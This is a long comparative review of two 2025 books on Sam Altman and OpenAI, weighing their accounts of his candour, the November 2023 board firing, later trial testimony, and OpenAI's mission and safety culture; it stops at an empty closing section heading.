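# Two books on Sam Altman and OpenAI: Keach Hagey's "The Optimist" and Karen Hao's "Empire of AI"

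## The two books and their portraits of Sam Altman

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* are reported histories of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Both came out on 20 May 2025. Hagey is a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, and RealClearBooks' *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025) traces her book to a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin published there in the spring of 2023. Her publisher, W. W. Norton, bills the book on its page *The Optimist* as the first biography of Altman. Hao has covered AI since 2018, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, and has worked for the Journal and MIT Technology Review. When she began reporting on OpenAI in 2019, she thought its people were the good guys, according to the introduction to *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*. She calls her book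 "a meditation on power", as quoted in Position Papers' *Asking important questions about AI*, and did not set out to write a corporate history.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the programmer Greg Brockman, argued that AI might be the most dangerous invention in human history. They therefore gave the board a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to the New Yorker passage in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Training large models cost far more than the founders had planned for. OpenAI then set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft, with investors' returns capped at a hundred times their stake, as John Lanchester explains in the London Review of Books. The nonprofit's directors kept control and could dismiss the chief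 executive.

OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Many of the people who most fear such systems belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". More than 700 of some 770 employees demanded his return, and he got his job back four days after the firing.

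Each book is in large part an attempt to say what kind of person the board had been dealing with.

### Hagey: the same man since Loopt

Hagey portrays an Altman who has hardly changed since Loopt, the company he left Stanford to build. In her account, he already had the habits that alarmed OpenAI's directors in 2023. Loopt made a phone app that showed people where their friends were. In 2005 it joined the first group of startups at Y Combinator, where the programmer Paul Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, gave very young founders a little money and a lot of coaching. The app never caught on, and Altman sold the company for $43 million in 2012.

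Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both books, relays Hagey's account of how managers at Loopt tried twice to remove Altman. Many of the company's top managers complained to the directors that he "sometimes said things that weren't true", and later a dozen senior leaders called for a new chief executive. His investors supported him both times.

Reviewers of the same chapters report different grievances against Altman. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* attributes the revolts to his pursuing his own ideas without informing colleagues. Publishers Weekly's *The Optimist* ties his narrow escape to a 2009 allegation that he had helped former colleagues reverse-engineer a competitor's code, which Altman denied knowing about beforehand. Hagey's argument depends on which complaint mattered most. The complaint about untruths looks like an early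 version of the board's in 2023. A revolt over new products would have little bearing on 2023, since plenty of founders in their early twenties pursue them without telling their managers first.

Her other strong parallel concerns how Altman uses fear. Loopt's app broadcast its users' locations, which raised obvious worries about stalking and surveillance. Altman dealt with them by "running straight at" them, in the phrase Transformer quotes. He brought up the dangers himself, with anyone who would listen, and used them to present Loopt as the company with the strict safeguards. He took the same message to Washington, suggesting that lawmakers could regulate the industry early and that Loopt could help them decide how. This clearly resembles OpenAI's later lobbying, and Transformer finds the likeness striking. Altman has spent years warning that AI could be catastrophic while offering OpenAI's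 help in writing the rules.

But the parallel is weaker evidence about Altman's character than it seems. Both a cynic trying to shape regulation in his own favour and a conscientious founder with a risky product would behave this way. Loopt's safeguards were at least partly real. Hindsight affects any biography, but it is a serious problem for *The Optimist*, which appeared eighteen months after Altman was fired, when reporters knew which sort of early episode to look for.

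Then comes Y Combinator itself. Graham chose Altman, at 28, to succeed him as president, and Altman held the post from 2014 to 2019. From 2015 he was also building OpenAI. Hagey reports that Livingston was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much of his time this was taking, and that she did not speak to him for years afterwards. (They did make up, at least in public. Livingston later had Altman on her podcast, The Social Radars, and introduced him as "a very special guest".)

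Hagey gives Altman's admirers plenty of room, and their praise is odd. Graham announced the succession in *Sam Altman for President*, where he called Altman "one of the smartest people I know" and wrote that recruiting him had taken more than a year. Graham also said, in the best-known line about Altman, that you could drop him on an island of cannibals and come back five years later to find him king. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Optimist*, the investor Peter Thiel told Hagey that people should treat Altman "as more of a messiah figure". Both men were praising Altman's force and did not vouch for his candour.

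The only person in *The Optimist* who defends Altman's ethics is a Y Combinator partner. "He is moral. He tries to do the right thing," the partner told Hagey, but added that Altman avoids conflict, communicates poorly and sometimes moves so fast "that he breaks trust". Transformer treats this as faint praise. It is also the closest the book comes to explaining Altman, as a man who means well but cannot bear to disappoint people face to face and moves on before the consequences arrive.

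### Hao: a record of manipulation

Hao tells many of the same stories. According to Transformer, she corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it. But she does not accept the partner's theory.

Her case rests mainly on the accounts of people who worked under Altman at OpenAI. She writes that several senior executives had described his behaviour as "abuse and manipulation", and that most of them stressed they could not trust what he told them. In her own summary, Altman, sometimes together with Brockman, had treated many people this way over the years, and he lied so habitually that he sometimes said things "he didn't even seem to believe himself". In her account of 2023, Altman was working gradually to obscure the directors' view and manoeuvring in ways that "prevented the board from ever being able to check him".

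The two books differ most clearly in how they use Graham's line about the cannibals. In Hagey's book, Lanchester observes, it sounds like a joke and mostly like a compliment. Hao treats it as evidence of an ambition so intense and unprincipled that it is faintly sinister. A former Y Combinator founder told her that Altman's smile is "super deliberate", and that the only uncontrolled one the founder ever saw came when Graham asked him to take over the firm. The Economist repeats this anecdote, which is memorable but very weak evidence, because one anonymous acquaintance is interpreting a facial expression years later, knowing how the story turned out.

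Hagey and Hao agree that Altman told people things that were not true, but they disagree about why. Hagey mainly attributes it to his aversion to conflict and Silicon Valley's taste for speed, while Hao sees it as a way of gaining and keeping power.

It is hard to tell from when the untruths occur whether Altman mainly wants to avoid unpleasant conversations or to win. If he is avoiding conversations, he should mislead people even when it gains him nothing, and sometimes when it hurts him, whereas if he is trying to win, the falsehoods should cluster where control is at stake. But for a chief executive these occasions are mostly the same, because the conversations he would most like to avoid are with directors, partners and senior staff, who can also limit what he does.

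A third possibility is that Altman believes what he says at the time. Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 that when Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". Jacobstein called this an extraordinary trait in an entrepreneur and said it might lead a person to stretch. His description is nearly the opposite of Hao's remark that Altman did not seem to believe his own words. Neither of them can know what Altman believes, and both descriptions could fit the same behaviour.

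Later reporting has tended to combine the two explanations. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026, and Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces its main passages. An unnamed OpenAI board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman combines a strong wish to be liked in any given interaction with an almost total lack of concern for the consequences of deceiving someone. The wish to be liked matches Hagey's portrait, and the lack of concern is much closer to Hao's. If the board member is right, the two portraits are partly compatible, because avoiding conflict would explain why Altman first says something untrue but would not excuse his failure to correct it.

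### How Altman left Y Combinator

Altman's departure from Y Combinator in 2019 is the best case for testing the two portraits, because the central witness has spoken about it publicly several times and some of the evidence is in writing.

Hagey's version, as The Economist relays it, is much harsher than one would expect from the more sympathetic of the two books. Graham and Livingston grew frustrated with Altman's moonlighting at OpenAI, Livingston fired him, and he left chaos behind. The board that was supposed to oversee him did not function. He had used Y Combinator equity to help lure recruits to OpenAI, which some partners saw as a possible conflict of interest, "or at least an unseemly leveraging of the YC brand". Conflict avoidance might explain why he did not tell Livingston how he was spending his days, but it does not explain his use of the equity.

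Hao presents the move as part of Altman's rise and emphasises the thinking he brought to OpenAI. Her chapter on it is titled "Ascension". According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, the chapter opens in March 2019, when Altman left Y Combinator for OpenAI, bringing the conviction that startups must aggressively outperform their competitors.

Graham says nobody fired Altman from Y Combinator. In 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman from OpenAI, said in an interview that Y Combinator had fired him too. Graham responded in a statement that Altman had run both organisations for several years. He wrote that when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, Y Combinator should find someone else, and Altman agreed. Graham said he would have been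 fine with Altman choosing Y Combinator instead: "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

The 2024 commentary *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* points out that even on this account, Altman had taken on two incompatible jobs and gave one up only when someone with power over him insisted. That seems a fair reading, though it bears on his ambition more than his honesty, and being told to choose is different from being fired.

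The New Yorker's account starts earlier and is less favorable to Altman. Farrow and Marantz report that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated that they complained to Graham. He and Livingston had a frank talk with Altman, and Graham then began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Graham told the magazine that he and Livingston lacked "the legal power to fire anyone" and could only "apply moral pressure". But in private, according to the article, he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Altman has maintained, publicly and in recent depositions, that Y Combinator never fired him, and he told the reporters that he did not resist leaving.

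Graham objected at once and explained the quotation. He wrote that after Altman resigned, a partner told him some of the partners had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had always said they were all happy, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every president of Y Combinator tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor said it too and was also mistaken.

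Graham's account carries some weight because he was there and is describing his own decision. The magazine's contrary account rests on several founders and partners, along with documents from the time. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, noticed that through a week of posts Graham insisted he had not removed Altman but never wrote that Altman was honest. Gruber (2026) also asked whether Y Combinator owns a stake in OpenAI, which would give it a reason to protect Altman's reputation. One commenter in the forum thread *Questions raised about OpenAI leader's trustworthiness* concluded that the episode should lower one's trust in Graham, whose denials may be accurate only in the sense that he had no formal power to dismiss anyone. That is probably too harsh. The two accounts are more compatible than the quarrel suggests, because partners could have been complaining in 2018 even if Livingston's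 ultimatum was, as Graham says, about the two jobs.

The argument over the word "fired" has drawn attention away from better evidence in a Y Combinator blog post. In May 2019, the post, which announced the firm's new president, included a note that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman of YC". Some months later the note read that he had stepped away from any formal position, and after that it disappeared. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, though Altman says he did not know until much later. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in 2023 that Altman proposed the chairmanship to smooth his exit and published the news before the partners had agreed to it, which they never did.

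If the Journal is right, Altman's announcement of a title his colleagues had not given him is the part of the episode that fits Hagey's gentler explanation least well. A man who dreads conflict might tell Graham that everyone was content, but announcing the title was bolder and served Altman's standing. He may still have mistaken a vague conversation for agreement and acted on it too soon, as Jacobstein's description would predict. He was also leaving a job, so the power at stake was modest. The episode supports the charge that he treats an agreement he wants as one he already has, but evidence for the long campaign of deception that Hao describes at OpenAI has to come from events there.

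### How reviewers judged the portraits

Most reviewers found that the facts in the two books supported a similar picture of Altman, and some thought Hagey judged him more kindly than her own reporting warranted. The Economist admires both books and says *The Optimist* is no hagiography, but complains that Hagey "explains away" some of Altman's behaviour as aversion to conflict and a habit of moving fast. It thinks Hao goes too far when she likens AI companies to colonial empires, but it calls her concerns about Altman valid based on the evidence in both books.

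Transformer finds both portraits damning, Hao's more so. On the row over agreements that restricted what departing employees could say about OpenAI, it finds Hagey "too quick to give Altman the last word" and Hao unsparing. It still prefers Hagey's book because she better connects Altman's youthful fibs to his decisions as head of one of the world's most consequential companies. Publishers Weekly is warmer, crediting Hagey with recognising Altman's brilliance in business without hiding his contradictions. Kirkus Reviews finds him worthier of close attention than most technology magnates, which is about as favourable a reading as Hagey's book allows. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls Hao's Altman "powerful and morally gray", a milder figure than the one in Transformer's quotations.

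The most searching criticism of Hagey's book comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025). In *On Sam Altman*, he writes that he wanted the biography to help him understand its subject from the inside, even a subject he might despise, but found Altman "opaque and distant" throughout. He was unsure whether Altman himself or the book was the reason, but suspected the book because the minor characters seemed just as remote.

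Before the firing, Altman spoke quite freely about the chance that AI would end in catastrophe. In 2023 he talked of "lights out for all of us" and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. After the firing, he went quiet on the subject. Häggström wants to know whether Altman had seen some reason for reassurance or had decided that such talk was bad for business, but he did not find the answer in *The Optimist*. Hagey did press Altman on whether turning OpenAI into a for-profit company had helped bring about the arms race it was founded to prevent. According to Publishers Weekly, he mostly equivocated.

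## The November 2023 firing: two accounts and the sworn testimony since

The nonprofit board shrank from nine members in early 2023 to six by the autumn. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent directors. The six could not agree on whom to add, so one director switching sides could decide who ran the company.

In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the excerpt from Hagey's book that The Wall Street Journal ran in March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz counts five of the original nine board members as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. Altman let three of those allies leave without replacing them. This fits poorly with Hao's portrait of a man always manoeuvring for control, since he could have secured the board for years by filling those seats.

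### How the directors came to fire Altman

Both books trace the firing to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer. Many people had assumed that the board's outside members started it.

In Hagey's account, Murati's complaint was about management. Brockman formally reported to her but went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. According to Transformer, she told Toner that Altman would say whatever would get people to do what he wanted, and would undermine them if that failed. When she raised her criticisms with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever's complaint was about research. Altman had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could set its direction, and the company lost months to the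 confusion.

Hao gives Sutskever a larger motive. Her sources told her he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which excerpts her adaptation of the book for The Atlantic, he told three directors that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button" for AGI.

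Sutskever sent Toner to talk to Murati, according to Hagey's account as relayed in Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. He then gave the independent directors a memo with dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies and other misconduct. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to fire Altman and remove Brockman as chairman.

Murati became interim chief executive. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reports that by Monday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Altman and Brockman were on their way to Microsoft. Nearly the whole staff demanded Altman's return. In Hao's telling, Sutskever lost his resolve once the company looked likely to fall apart, and he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. Altman came back on terms under which Sutskever,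 Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Hao recounts that Altman then needed respected, big-name people to fill them (Reformed Journal, 2026).

### The directors' grounds

Hagey's list of what the directors held against Altman is long. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of her excerpt, covers part of it, and Mowshowitz goes through it point by point. Five items matter most:

- Altman told the board that three enhancements to GPT-4 had the approval of the joint safety board, the OpenAI and Microsoft body that was meant to clear certain releases before launch. Toner found that it had approved only one.
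- Microsoft ran a test of GPT-4 in India without that body's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach.
- Altman had taken personal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, without informing the board. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.
- After Toner published an article critical of OpenAI, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing.
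- Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, from safety review. The company's top lawyer denied having said so.

The India test was primarily Microsoft's lapse, and Altman is accused of keeping quiet about it. Mowshowitz thinks the remark about McCauley alone justified firing him. If true, it is the most serious of these allegations, because directors cannot supervise a chief executive who invents their colleagues' opinions to change who sits on the board. Toner had made much the same accusation in 2024. In Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she says the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them and had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

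Hao confirms that the directors discovered a breach of the joint safety board's procedures. She goes further than Hagey in explaining such episodes, writing that shortly before the firing Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". She also reports that he seemed to keep lying while the directors confronted him about his lies, a detail that Transformer highlights.

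### Why the board would not explain itself

The board announced that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (quoted in mjtsai, 2023, *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*). It gave no examples then or in the following days, when examples might have changed the outcome.

Hagey says the board withheld its examples because they would have exposed Murati. Much of the evidence came from her, and anyone at OpenAI who heard about a false remark to the chief technology officer would have known that she had reported it. The directors were also counting on her to hold the company together. Yet they asked her to take over without telling her why they had fired Altman, and as Mowshowitz says, wanting to protect her as a source does not explain that.

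Murati had to face a frightened staff with nothing to tell them, and she soon turned against the board. She was also texting Altman, and jurors later saw an exchange in which he asked whether things were "directionally good or bad" and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

The staff had their own reasons. Hao mentions the board's lack of clarity, but also money, since some employees stood to lose a chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Executives then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever's later testimony, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about the nonprofit's duties, which were to humanity and not to the company, but her answer was disastrous as an appeal to people deciding that week whether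 to quit.

Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, read Hao as faulting Sutskever and Murati for moving too slowly and never winning over the other executives. Sutskever has since testified that the process was "rushed", and he blamed the directors' inexperience. Hao and Sutskever may both be right, because the complaints built up for months and the board then acted within weeks, without lining up anyone who could explain the decision to the staff.

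### Safety or honesty?

Hagey opens her excerpt with a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing. At the dinner, Peter Thiel warned Altman about the influence of effective altruism inside OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*. Someone who read only that scene would conclude that people who feared an AI catastrophe forced Altman out.

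Mowshowitz thinks this is false, and that Hagey's own reporting refutes it. He says the directors fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct, because he lied to them, withheld important facts and mistreated his senior staff. In his account, Altman's allies then spread the story of a plot by effective altruists, which was easy to believe because the movement was unpopular at the time. He argues that either the directors had a duty to remove Altman or they are lying about what happened. Mowshowitz has long been worried about AI risk himself and has an obvious interest in clearing people who share the worry, but the grounds Hagey lists do support him, since none of them is a complaint that OpenAI was building AGI too fast.

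But his dilemma is too simple. Directors can sincerely believe secondhand reports that are mistaken or incomplete. In that case, they are not lying, and their duty is less clear than he suggests.

Hao sees the firing as part of a longer struggle. Asked about it in Democracy Now!'s 2025 interview *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, she describes years of clashes between "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity, over how quickly to build and release the technology. Big Think's introduction to her opening chapter describes a rift over whether private capital would corrupt the mission. This explains well why people at OpenAI distrusted each other, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the vote. The for-profit subsidiary was already more than four years old by November 2023. And according to Hao's own sources, Sutskever complained that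 Altman was slowing research down, which a doomer would be unlikely to object to.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post made the best objection to choosing between the two explanations: some of Altman's alleged failures of candour were about AI safety. Three of the five grounds above concern the joint safety board. Mowshowitz thinks that skipping the review of GPT-4 Turbo was not a crazy decision, and that the offence was lying about what the lawyers had said. But a board that receives false reports about safety reviews cannot tell which skipped reviews are harmless and which are dangerous. So even directors who did not think any particular model was dangerous could conclude that, under Altman, they would never find out if one was.

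OpenAI's reply rests on an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which was hired by two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review had found that the old board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI released a summary rather than a full report. Asked later about the review, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too far removed to judge the investigation.

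The finding on safety is evidence against the idea that the directors panicked over a dangerous model, but it is consistent with their being unable to trust what Altman told them about safety reviews. The dispute was over honesty and oversight, and safety was a large part of what the directors were supposed to oversee.

### Sutskever under oath

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is the best source for checking either book's account.

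Much of Sutskever's testimony supports the two accounts. His memo ran to 52 pages, and on the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, and he confirmed Hagey's statement that he was waiting for the board's make-up to allow it, by which he meant a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way to make them disappear. This matches Hagey's description of Sutskever as terrified of discovery.

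He corrected a smaller point in Hagey's account, that he had expected the employees to cheer. He said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way, which was just as bad a misjudgment. He also said he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had.

The books' picture of Sutskever and Murati as instigators needs some adjustment. Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, but he compiled the dossier because they then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. According to Global News, Toner has testified that Sutskever's approach was a starting point for the decision.

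His answers about evidence most weakened the memo's credibility. Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about each allegation and whether he had checked it with the people involved. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had based his claim that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He said that checking with the people named "didn't occur to me". The memo suggested witnesses whom the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

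Hao's corroboration of Hagey may not be fully independent, because some of what they agree on may come from one executive's screenshots. The screenshots are still documents from the time, which makes them better evidence than memories collected two years later. Sutskever also knew about at least one episode firsthand, because he was one of the two researchers to whom Altman had made conflicting promises.

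Sutskever's deposition does little to clarify the story about McCauley, although he was the person Altman had supposedly misled. He recalled discussing Toner's possible departure with Altman but not the specifics. He had found her article, which he recalled as praising Anthropic, "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported her removal. He may therefore have needed little persuading, though that would not excuse inventing McCauley's opinion.

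The deposition also contains the best support for the story that the firing was a plot motivated by AI safety. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the firing, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic, the rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the idea but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

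OpenAI's lawyer also asked about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, and about the marriage of its co-founder Holden Karnofsky to Daniela Amodei. These connections were real, and they suggest where some directors might have turned for help once the company was collapsing, but the talks with Anthropic came after the vote. Sutskever, the director whose vote made the firing possible, said nothing in his testimony to suggest that he or anyone else fired Altman in order to hand OpenAI to Anthropic.

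Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. These financial interests make his criticism of Altman more credible and are a reason for slight caution about his concessions on the process.

### The New Yorker and the trial

Farrow and Marantz added to the evidence with a New Yorker investigation that drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. They called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). They also reported that some directors took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with the future of humanity.

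Amodei's notes are valuable because he left OpenAI well before 2023, so they cannot be based on Murati's screenshots. But he is not a neutral witness. He now leads OpenAI's main competitor, and according to Sutskever's memo, he had sought to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever and Murati also later founded AI companies. All three had reasons to think badly of Altman by 2026, but they had written down or voiced their complaints while they still worked for him.

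On 6 May 2026, the court in Oakland played Murati's recorded deposition. A lawyer asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she had found Altman honest with her. According to an account quoted by Futurism, she paused for a very long time and then said, "Not always". She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. Her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

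She also testified that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review. Her testimony is stronger evidence than the memo, in which Sutskever was repeating what she had told him. It supports Hagey's account of what Altman said to her, but it does not settle whether Altman lied or had misunderstood Kwon. Kwon's own recollection would be important evidence on that question.

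Toner and McCauley appeared the next day, also on video. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that one former director described a "toxic culture of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives their reasons for firing him as concerns about his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. Those reasons fit Mowshowitz's reading better than a conflict between boomers and doomers. The directors have good reason to prefer this version, since it is easier to defend than a dispute about AI's existential risk, but they have also kept to it since their first statement in 2023.

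Altman took the stand on 12 May. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said under cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He criticised how the board had removed him, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* records. He was mainly denying intent, so some of his statements could still have been untrue. Hagey and Hao both go further. Hagey calls the remark about McCauley his most egregious lie, in Mowshowitz's summary, and Hao describes habitual manipulation. The GPT-4 enhancements, the India test and the Startup Fund are harder to judge, because Altman told his board very little and each omission could have been either concealment or carelessness.

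After a three-week trial, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That finding meant the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody had asked them whether Altman lied to his directors.

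## OpenAI's mission and safety culture: a strained ideal or an empire

OpenAI promised to build AGI for the benefit of all humanity, and by the spring of 2025 investors valued it at $300 billion. In Hagey's account, many people at the company sincerely believed in the mission, but it conflicted with the need for money and computing power, and the nonprofit structure could not reconcile the two. Hao thinks the mission itself helped OpenAI gather money and power.

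### Hagey: a structure that could not hold

Hagey traces Altman's interest in AI to long before there was money in it. He told her that as a child in St Louis he thought computers would someday learn to think. According to Transformer, he supposedly put AI at the top of his list of things to work on when he started college. These stories are weak evidence, since Altman already ran OpenAI when he told Hagey about his childhood. Several researchers left good jobs because they thought OpenAI was neglecting its mission, which is better evidence that people believed in it.

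When Microsoft first invested in 2019, Dario Amodei's main safety demand was a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. It required OpenAI to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely and to give that rival its resources. As the deal closed, Amodei discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. Altman's firing in November 2023 exposed a similar weakness, since the directors could not make anyone stay and work for his successor.

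OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion from investors in late 2024. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) explains that this money would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. After the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26% of the business and Microsoft held 27%.

On this view, almost any chief executive would have ended up in roughly the same place. That explains well why the structure changed, but it explains less about the safety culture. Needing capital does not require anyone to tell directors that the joint safety board has cleared a release when it has not. The Economist goes further and says Hagey appears to think that the quest for superintelligent AI justifies the means. She may only regard Altman's methods as normal for Silicon Valley, a milder position that still largely excuses him.

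### Hao: a mission that gathers power

Hao's argument starts from the vagueness of AGI. When she visited OpenAI in 2019, she asked Brockman and Sutskever why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem rather than another. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*, that Brockman paused for around 12 seconds. Hao says there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI, so the people pursuing it are acting on belief. In her interview with Democracy Now!, she called the movements around AGI "quasi-religious".

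OpenAI's mission is too vague to guide research well, but Hao thinks it is very useful to the company. In 2015 the mission meant publishing research and staying free of financial pressure. A year later, Sutskever told the other founders that it was fine not to share the science. The mission then came to mean capping profits, later selling access to a model that OpenAI did not release, and by 2022 releasing products as fast as possible. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* quotes the passage in which Hao lists these changes. She calls the mission "a uniquely potent formula" for consolidating resources, because talented people rally to it and whoever is in charge can reinterpret it to suit the next step.

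Hao is not entirely consistent about where this formula came from. She opens the book with a line Altman quoted on his blog in 2013, that the most successful people build religions, but she also allows in the book that the mission may have begun as sincere idealism. On Democracy Now! she said Altman chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission because he could not match Google's money and needed another way to recruit. Both accounts could be true, since a founder can believe in a cause and also notice that it attracts good engineers. If so, the mission's success as a recruiting tool does not show that Altman designed it as one.

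OpenAI chose to improve its models by using ever more data and computing power, and Hao insists it had alternatives. Her main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose makers said they had trained it for around $6 million with techniques researchers had already published. She also praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. The station asked its community for permission and recordings, then built a speech recognition tool from a couple of hundred hours of audio.

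Neither example supports Hao's argument as strongly as she wants. DeepSeek's cost figure left out earlier research and experiments, and its engineers were catching up with abilities that American companies had already demonstrated. Te Hiku built a good tool for one task, but few people doubt that small models can do that. Still, DeepSeek shows that the computing power needed for a given ability can fall a lot, so OpenAI could have put more effort into efficiency.

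Once scaling worked for OpenAI, its rivals adopted it too. Even Musk built an enormous data centre in Memphis, and Hao says around 35 unlicensed methane turbines powered it.

*The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) describes people Hao met while reporting on the harms of AI development. They included a worker in Kenya who earned a couple of dollars an hour filtering violent and toxic text for OpenAI, a refugee in Colombia who competed for pennies on data-labelling platforms, and activists in Chile and Uruguay who were fighting data centres that threatened to take drinking water during droughts. Hao compares the AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they claim data, land and water that are not theirs and underpay the workers who make the data usable. They also employ so many of the leading researchers that the public learns about AI largely from the companies. They justify all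 of this with a promise to benefit humanity, much as European empires spoke of civilising the people they ruled.

Hao ends her argument with the boomers and doomers, who quarrel over safety but both think that AGI is possible and coming soon. Each group concludes that it must control the technology itself. In Hao's view, their quarrel helps the companies, because a warning of extinction makes AI sound as important as a promise of utopia does. She asked believers of both kinds how exactly AGI would lead to the future they expected, and says they could not tell her. One boomer, asked how AGI would feed the hungry, was not sure but thought it might help the middle class.

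### Anthropic, the 2024 departures and the exit agreements

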